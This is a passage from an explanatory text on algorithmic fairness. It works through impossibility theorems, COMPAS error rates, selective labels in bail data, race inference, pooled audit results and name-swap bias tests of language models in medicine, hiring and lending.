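Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and in both groups the tool catches 60% of true cases and 60% of its flags are right. In the first group, the base rate is 50%. The tool catches 300 of the 500 true cases and makes 500 flags, so 200 flags are wrong. The other 500 people are not true cases, and 200 of them are flagged, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, the base rate is 30%. The tool catches 180 of the 300 true cases and makes 300 flags, so 120 are wrong. Since 700 people in this group are not true cases, the false positive rate is about 17%.

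Bringing the first group down to 17% while still catching 60% of its true cases would require 78% of the tool's flags in that group to be right. If the flags stayed only as reliable as before, the tool could catch only 26% of the group's true cases.

In Broward County, the difference in base rates alone would have produced a large gap in false positive rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS flagged 63% of those who reoffended, and 61% of those it flagged did reoffend. If both figures had been the same for Black and white defendants, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

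### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova's theorem follows from the equation. If base rates differ between two groups, a tool with equal PPV in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. A perfect predictor is one such tool, and it also never misses anyone it should flag.

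Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 30%, the outcome is true for 30%.
- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the outcome is not true have the same average score in both groups.
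- Balance for the positive class: people for whom it is true have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people in the group without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, this equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

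Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet all three, but that score would be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result: if a score nearly meets all three conditions, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgments of risk as much as to software.

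Real tools are far from the perfect-prediction exception. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen person who isn't one. It is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools. They also report that very few validation studies of court tools publish calibration figures, although calibration is a standard defence of such tools.

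The theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, but improving one measure doesn't always make another worse. If the tool in the worked example caught 80% of true cases in both groups and 80% of its flags were right in both, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 9%. The gap would shrink from 23 percentage points to 11, and predictive parity would still hold.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turned this into a general formula for yes-or-no outcomes. It covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

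miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

The left side adds up the violations of the three conditions, weighted towards scores and outcomes where both groups are well represented. The last term on the right is one group's share of the people for whom the outcome is true, minus its share of the rest. A more accurate score therefore lowers the total violation, but at a fixed level of accuracy, reducing one violation means increasing another. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell. Violations can be positive or negative, so the total can be small even when there are large gaps, because a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other.

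The conflict can disappear when the outcome is an amount. Elzayn and Goldin give an abstract example, which can be adapted to medical costs. Suppose costs are spread evenly from £0 to £10,000, and a model knows only whether each patient will cost more or less than £5,000, so it predicts either £7,500 or £2,500. Suppose also that 90% of the expensive half and 10% of the cheap half belong to group B, and that within each half, cost is unrelated to group. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups, and patients with the same actual cost get the same prediction regardless of group, even though the groups' average costs differ and the model is far from perfect.

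An agency can also aim for one measure in its scores and another in its decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar on when calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Chouldechova's theorem still applies to those decisions, so they cannot also satisfy predictive parity when base rates differ. With a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, 75% of flags would be correct in a group with a base rate of 50%, but only 56% in a group with a base rate of 30%.

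Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters, as Amsterdam did when it adjusted Smart Check. Adding more measures doesn't remove the choice. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, because groups can always differ in some way the checklist doesn't cover.

### Do unequal error rates show bias?

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that comparing error rates is the wrong test of fairness. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is distributed across the whole group, including people far from the threshold, and that distribution varies from group to group.

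Suppose every risk score is exactly right and a judge detains anyone with a 50% or higher risk of reoffending. Group A has 100 defendants at 10% risk and 100 at 60%, while group B has 160 at 10% and 40 at 60%. The judge treats people with the same risk identically. Yet of the 130 people in A who would not reoffend, 40 go to jail, a false positive rate of 31%. In B, 16 out of 160 do, a rate of 10%. Now suppose police start arresting more people from A for trivial offences, adding 200 defendants at 10% risk. The judge releases all of them and A's false positive rate falls to 13%, though nobody in A is better off.

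Forcing false positive rates to match has drawbacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of a violent rearrest in Broward County, where the recorded rate was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. They supposed that the best risk threshold for detaining anyone was 25%. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper assigns these two figures to the opposite groups, but its argument only works this way round.) A court would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. If the victims of violence mostly live in the defendant's own community, Black residents would suffer most of the extra crime. Blurring the scores of Black defendants also equalised the rates, but it left those scores barely better than random, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76.

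The same problem arises when being flagged helps a person. In a diabetes-screening example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), doctors screen every patient whose risk is above 1.5%. This misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Moving the thresholds to 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients equalises the miss rate at 0.7%, but doctors then screen some white patients who don't need it and skip some Asian patients who do.

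#### Replies

Chouldechova's analysis contains one reply to the risk-distribution objection, which is that the burden on people who would not have reoffended is real whatever causes it. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for these people differs between groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose a COMPAS flag had meant 30 extra days in jail. Black defendants who were never rearrested would have served 13.5 extra days on average, and comparable white defendants 7. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical defence of the objection, holds that such a gap still doesn't show that any individual faced an unfairly high risk of error. Both points can be true, because the false positive rate is a good measure of who bears the burden of mistakes even though it is a poor test of whether everyone faced the same threshold.

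Another reply is that nobody observes true risk. If police catch a larger share of one group's reoffenders, the same threshold for risk of arrest corresponds to a different risk of reoffending in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this and see no easy solution. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences.

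Calibrated scores don't guarantee fair treatment. The lender with thin files on group B, described earlier, had perfectly calibrated scores and still refused every safe borrower in that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with the example of a bank that deliberately looks only at postcodes so that it can turn down Black applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone would call a model unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its makers could fix that without unreasonably harming predictions for others.

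Calibration across one set of groups also does not guarantee calibration across another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. The philosopher Brian Hedden regards calibration as necessary for fairness because a given score should provide the same evidence for everyone. Lily Hu replies that no imperfect tool can achieve this for every group a person belongs to.

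Some philosophers look instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for every Black reoffender it missed, but about 0.8 white defendants for every white reoffender it missed. This might suggest that the tool treated wrongful jailing as less serious when the defendant was Black. Deborah Hellman thinks such a difference suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it, because the ratio also changes with the base rate. If mistakes harm one group more, for example because its members are poorer and bail hurts them more, Long argues that a fair decision-maker should set a different threshold for that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow for this, since their case for a single threshold assumes that errors harm everyone equally.

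### Causal measures

All the measures described so far use only scores, outcomes and group membership, so they can't distinguish a tool that reacts to race from one that reacts to something race has affected. Causal measures are meant to do so by comparing a person's result with the one they would have received if a trait such as race had been different. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits the best-known version, counterfactual fairness, to Kusner and colleagues, who based it on Judea Pearl's framework for causal reasoning.

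The answer depends on what else changes along with the trait. Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant who earns £20,000 and would refuse a white applicant on the same income. If only the applicant's race changes, the result stays the same, so race has no direct effect. But suppose discrimination at work has held down her pay, and she would have earned £26,000 if she were white, which is enough to be approved. Then race affects the result through income. According to the annotated bibliography *Algorithmic fairness*, Plečko and Bareinboim link a direct path from the trait to the decision with the legal concept of disparate treatment, and any path, direct or indirect, with disparate impact.

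To calculate the indirect effect, an analyst needs a model of how race affects income, education, address and the other variables in the file. Nobody can observe the same person living as a member of another race, so the model rests partly on assumptions the analyst can't confirm from the data. The analyst also has to decide which paths are acceptable, and statistical methods can't settle that question. For example, a hiring tool that favours better-qualified applicants may seem fair even when past discrimination affected who got the qualifications.

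Some philosophers think it is a badly formed question to ask how a tool would treat the same person if their race or sex were different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example of a tool that learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it means to be a man in a given society, the tool has in a sense used sex even though no field in the data records it. On this view, a lower income or heavier policing may be part of what race is, and if analysts remove all such differences to compare the "same" person with a different race, what remains is no longer race. Beigang, by contrast, assumes that analysts can match people who are alike in everything except race and compare how a tool treats them.

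Weinberger proposes keeping the causal approach but asking about the signals of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job applicant's CV, even though nobody can say exactly who she would have been if she had been born into another race.

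## Missing outcomes, missing group data and pooled results

Auditors often don't know what the people in their data went on to do, or which group each person belongs to. Without that information, even a correct formula can give the wrong gap between groups.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

A court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if a judge releases them. This selective-labels problem, described above as a flaw in training data, also distorts audits.

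Suppose 700 defendants in each of groups A and B would stay out of trouble if released, and a tool flags 210 of them in each group, so the actual false positive rate is 30% in both. Judges release everyone the tool doesn't flag, but they also release 140 of the wrongly flagged people in A and only 70 in B. An auditor who looks only at released people finds 140 false positives out of 630 in A (22%) and 70 out of 560 in B (12.5%). The tool appears to favour B because judges jailed more of B's false positives, which removed them from the count.

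As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so missing outcomes don't affect them. The simplest way to correct error rates is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same records. If a court releases one in four defendants with a certain record, the auditor counts each released defendant four times. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists this reweighting among several standard methods that rely on the same assumption.

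The assumption behind reweighting fails when judges act on information that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and a judge releases 50, of whom 10 reoffend. Reweighting gives a rate of 20% for all 100. But if the judge jailed the other 50 because they made threats in court, perhaps 30 of them would have reoffended, and the true rate is 40%. Without any assumption about the judge, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

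Ranges that wide can still be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes prove that a different tool would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. This matters in American employment law, where a practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

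### Lenient and strict judges

Random assignment of cases can replace some of the guesswork. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used it to compare an algorithm with New York City's bail judges. Cases there reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see a similar mix of defendants.

Suppose two judges hear 1,000 cases each. The lenient one releases 900 people and the strict one 800. Researchers know how all 900 people released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can have an algorithm choose the riskiest 100 of them to jail. If 90 of the remaining 800 miss court or commit a crime, compared with 120 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate. This comparison uses only known outcomes, so it can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even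 lenient judges jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the team simulated several possibilities for those defendants.

In simulations, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, and the stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest.

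Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a court could make these gains while reducing racial disparities, if it followed a suitable rule every time. But an accurate score can also widen those disparities, as later work on the same city's courts found.

### Comparing people who would behave alike

If judges release a larger share of white defendants than Black defendants, the gap could come from discrimination, differences in risk, or both. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) separates the two by comparing white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that all of them would miss court or be arrested again if released, or that none of them would.

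Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed misconduct if released, but the method needs only the average rate for each group. A judge who released everyone would provide a direct measure of that rate, but no such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolate from judges with high release rates. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of group A see misconduct by 20%, 25% and 30% of the people they release, then a judge who released everyone would presumably see about 35%.

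With the averages in hand, the rest is arithmetic:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (extrapolated) | 350 | 430 |
| Released | 800 | 730 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 200 | 219 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 57% | 51% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 92% | 90% |

The raw gap in release rates is 7 percentage points. Among defendants who would behave alike if released, the gap is about 6 points for those who would commit misconduct and just under 3 for those who wouldn't. Weighting these gaps by the two groups' shares of all defendants (39% and 61%) gives an average gap of 4 points, which differences in risk can't explain.

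The real figures for New York between 2008 and 2013 were similar. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher, and at least 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential. Also controlling for criminal history and type of charge would reduce the 4.2 points by 0.7, but Arnold and colleagues argue against this because discrimination in policing can lengthen a person's record.

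Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) had already applied the same idea to software in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They trained a model on released defendants, without data on race, and set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points. Both gaps were wider than the corresponding gaps in judges' decisions. A simpler model, similar to the scores that courts use, left a gap of 6.7 points.

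They also estimate that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the model would release about 65% of white people and 49% of Black people. Among those who wouldn't, the racial gap in release rates was too small to distinguish from zero. So the disparity came mainly from leniency towards risky white defendants, and an auditor who checked only false positive rates might have missed it.

Selective labels had little effect on this measurement. An estimate using only released defendants was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The effect may have been small because New York released most defendants, so the same may not hold for a lender that rejects most applicants.

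Missing outcomes can also bias a model's predictions. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A version that corrected for selection and adjusted each input for race removed that gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error.

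All of this works only if the pattern among lenient judges continues up to a release rate of 100%, and if cases are assigned at random to many decision-makers. A firm with one recruiter has no variation between decision-makers to use.

### Judges with other aims

When sentencing, judges weigh retribution and deterrence as well as risk, so researchers can't tell from a low-risk defendant's jail sentence whether the judge misjudged the risk. Bail decisions suit this research better because New York law told judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. Even so, a judge might worry more about violent crime than about missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this problem and found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime.

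Rambachan, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, reanalysed the same data while assuming less about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases where judges make such mistakes worked better than leaving every case to the judges. Whether the algorithm should decide every case depended on the court's goals.

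Judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct, which also complicates estimates of discrimination. If judges release parents of young children more readily, and such parents are more common in one group, part of the gap in release rates between equally risky defendants would come from concern for children. Arnold and colleagues would still count that part as disparate impact, because they treat the risk of misconduct as the only legitimate ground for detention. In hiring or sentencing, where several aims may be legitimate, an auditor would first have to decide which ones to allow for.

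### Outcomes that reflect policing

Even when everyone is released, rearrest data miss offences that police don't detect, which distorts some measures far more than others. In the earlier example, 30% of people in each group reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and a third in group B. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, police catch flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often, and a tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else. The tool treats the groups identically, flagging 320 people in each, of whom 180 (56%) reoffend.

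| | True rate, both groups | Measured in A | Measured in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 56% | 28% | 19% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 29% |

Both false positive rates are too high, but they are still close together. But the share of correct flags makes the tool look much too harsh on B, the group that police watch less closely. An agency that tried to correct this by lowering B's scores would create a bias against A.

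The same reasoning weakens Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which was that its flags were about equally reliable for both races. If police in Broward County caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, flagged Black defendants were less likely than flagged white defendants to have reoffended.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which don't depend on how many officers patrol an area. But people can miss hearings because they lack transport or childcare. Arnold and colleagues found similar discrimination in bail decisions when they defined misconduct in other ways, but they caution that their method takes earlier inequalities as given. A finding of no gap would show only that bail judges had added nothing to the effects of policing, housing and work.

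### Missing group data

Sometimes the data include outcomes but not people's demographic groups. In the hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. US proposals to end workforce demographic reporting would leave auditors with even less data.

A common American workaround is to infer race from surname and address, using census data. The method, Bayesian improved surname geocoding, starts with the racial make-up of people who share the surname and then adjusts for where the person lives:

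probability of a race ∝ share of that race among people with the surname × share of all people of that race who live in the area

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to six in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 80% chance of being Black. This calculation assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated.

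Mistakes in inferring race can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of 1,000 white applicants and 60% of 1,000 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the inference mislabels a random 20% of each group, the approval rate is 76% for those labelled white and 64% for those labelled Black. The ratio is now 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knows the error rates, perhaps from a sample of people who stated their race, can correct for them. In this example, the mislabelling shrinks the gap to 60% of its true size, so dividing the observed 12-point gap by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points.

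That fix works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the decision, and they often aren't, because address is connected with income as well as race. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants in a poor neighbourhood and 80% in a rich one, regardless of race. Each neighbourhood has 1,000 applicants, all Black or white, with Black applicants making up 70% in the poor one and 30% in the rich one. The true approval rates are 59% for Black applicants and 71% for white ones, a ratio of 0.83. If the auditor labels everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood, the rates become 50% and 80% and the ratio falls to 0.63, so the inference exaggerates the gap here.

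Many auditors use the probabilities instead of assigning each person a single race, so someone with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a white one. In the neighbourhood example, this recovers the true gap exactly. In the first example, it makes the estimate worse, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 7. Weighting by probability works when race makes no difference to the decision once name and address are taken into account. If the lender treats Black and white neighbours differently, which may be what an auditor most wants to know, this method tends to understate the gap.

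### Pooled results

An auditor with complete data can still go wrong by adding up unlike decisions. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each of groups A and B apply for each:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Second job | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Both jobs together | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one by disadvantaging group B and the other by disadvantaging group A, but the pooled figures for the two groups are equal. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues examined, the vendor's pooled figures also passed while some individual jobs failed.

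Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 40% for another. If three quarters of group A but only a quarter of group B apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 70% for A and 50% for B. This gap may still matter to someone asking why so few people from group B apply for the job with better odds.

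Pooling can also hide gaps between groups defined by more than one trait, such as race and gender. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 Black women, 70 of 100 Black men, 70 of 100 white women and 50 of 100 white men. The overall recommendation rate is 60% for Black applicants, white applicants, women and men. But the impact ratio for Black women, compared with either Black men or white women, is 0.71.

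### Small groups and many tests

Splitting the data into finer groups can reveal differences that pooled results hide, but it leaves fewer people in each group. Two sexes, four racial groups, three age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 48 combinations. With 2,400 applicants, each combination would have an average of only 50 people, and rare combinations would have far fewer.

Small groups make real gaps hard to detect. Suppose the selection rates in the earlier z-test example, 50% and 35%, are the tool's true rates. With 30 applicants from each group, the test would detect the gap only about 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 170 applicants from each group. Adding applicants only from the larger group helps only somewhat. With 3,000 from the better-treated group and 30 from the other, the test would detect the gap about 37% of the time. Bommasani and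 colleagues left out jobs where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race, and they expect their results to understate the problem partly for this reason.

Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If a vendor's tool is fair in all 100 of its jobs and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, about five will look unfair by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the audit's own false discovery rate. It aims to keep false alarms to 5%, on average, of the results the auditor reports as unfair.

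Suppose five tests give p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, the first four are significant at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni requires 0.01 or less, so only the first is significant. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then counts every result up to the last one at or below its threshold as significant, which gives the first three.

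In the hiring data, correcting for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method reduced the number of jobs showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 of 772 to about 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 of 748 to about six. The jobs that dropped out may still be unfair, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

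## Tests that change only a person's stated identity

An auditor without outcome data or records of applicants' race can still test a tool by inventing applicants. The auditor writes one CV, patient history or loan file, submits it several times with a different name or stated trait, and compares the tool's answers. Nothing else in the file changes, so a consistent difference in the answers comes from the name or trait. Such tests are easy to run on language models, which accept free text and can process thousands of invented files in a day.

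### How the test works

Economists developed the method to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s. CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) describe both experiments in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and run the same kind of test on 14 language models.

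Most pairs of identical CVs get the same answer twice, so the evidence lies in the pairs that don't. Gao and colleagues asked each model whether to call a candidate for a phone screen. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,396 of 24,024 pairs got different answers. Only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 of these, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain so lopsided a split:

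χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it is 186.

Language models usually have some randomness, so they can give different answers to the same file. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which six models changed their clinical decision in between 2.5% and 23.7% of exact repeats. An audit's finding that a new name altered 15% of a model's answers therefore means little unless we also know how many answers change when the name stays the same. The direction of the changes is more informative. If 150 answers change out of 1,000 pairs, an even split of 75 in each direction looks like noise, but a split of 120 to 30 does not.

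### Medicine

Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' own institution, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled low-income. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to get a recommendation for urgent care, an invasive procedure or a mental-health assessment.

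In her review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) adds that these patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing. She reports that LGBTQIA+ groups received mental-health recommendations six to seven times as often as other groups. But the study also used doctors' judgments as a benchmark, so the comparison may be with what doctors thought necessary.

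The income result matches a familiar inequality in which richer patients get more care. The other results are harder to interpret, because urgent care gives a Black patient more care, and a psychiatric assessment can help one patient but insult another who came in with a broken wrist.

Mental health also stood out in a smaller study of stomach and bowel complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) asked ten models four questions about 100 invented patients. Each patient appeared in one version without an identity label and 33 versions with one. The clearest differences from the unlabelled version were in mental-health referrals, where the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for patients on low incomes. If a model refers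 20% of unlabelled patients, odds 1.5 times as high mean that it refers about 27%. A single ChatGPT model drafted all the cases, and the researchers tried only one wording of the questions, so the exact figures may differ with other prompts.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* found much larger effects in OpenEvidence, a medical search tool that tens of thousands of American doctors use every day. The study applied Omar and colleagues' test to the tool, using 100 cases and 20 labels. OpenEvidence recommended mental-health screening for 9% of unlabelled patients, 22% to 24% of those labelled transgender, 47% of Black transgender women and 78% to 87% of homeless patients. Its answers on triage, tests and treatment hardly varied with the label.

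One possible reason is that labels matter less when a model has written criteria to apply. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* supports this idea with 5.3 million judgments about whether invented patients could join a clinical trial. On a five-point scale, most labels moved the eligibility score by less than 0.05, and even homelessness lowered it by 0.12. But when the models judged how well a patient would stick to the treatment, a question with no set criteria, homelessness lowered the score by 0.6 points.

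#### Triage and pain

Emergency triage doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since hospitals have written guidelines for it. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took the records of about 200 real emergency patients and gave seven models 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups. Five of the models gave significantly different priority to different races. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap. On a scale where 1 is the most urgent, it rated white men 3.05 on average and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women 2.38 for the same symptoms.

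Lee and colleagues describe white men as the least favoured group in every model, but their averages show this in only three of the seven, including one tie. The models are also old now. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced its widest gap by about two thirds, and o3-mini, a model built to reason before answering, showed no significant differences.

Where these gaps exist, they are mostly in the opposite direction from those among human staff. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to get too low a priority.

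American doctors undertreat pain in minority patients, another well-documented human bias. Young and Matthews tested whether models copy it by running 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases. They varied the patient's race (four options) and sex (two), either stating these outright or signalling them through a name. In the main analysis, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The result is firm for pain ratings, where they could rule out differences of more than one point in ten. It is less firm for opioids, because the first part of the study could have missed gaps of up to about 20 percentage points. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients.

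The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's.

Results from outside the United States are also mixed. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese models on 19 cases. In 11 cases, changing the patient's sex, ethnicity, income, education or insurance changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis, mostly without consistently favoring any group. However, the models more often suggested sending patients to another hospital if they were poor, uninsured or from an ethnic minority, which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign of refusing treatment.

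### Hiring and lending

The first large audits of language models in hiring mostly found the kind of bias that the field experiments had found in employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description, and the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models writing emails to job applicants favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the result depended on the prompt. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) used 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay and found that white women's names did best. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and sex.

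Newer tests often show the opposite. The table gives some of Gao and colleagues' results in percentage points. A positive number means white or male names got more callbacks, and a negative number means Black or female names did.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no detectable gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
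| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The largest racial gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white candidates or men. Most of the gaps are small. If a model calls back 60% of one group and 57% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

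A model can favour a group on one question and penalise it on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as better qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. Testing only the hiring decision would have shown a bias in favour of women.

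There are fewer tests of lending, and their results also conflict. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave models mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score, and the models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage files matched on income, credit score, location and loan size, with one of 15 Black or 15 white names on each file. The models' decisions were fair, but their internal workings were biased. A swap test alone would have missed this bias because it compares only the decisions.

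### Why the direction differs

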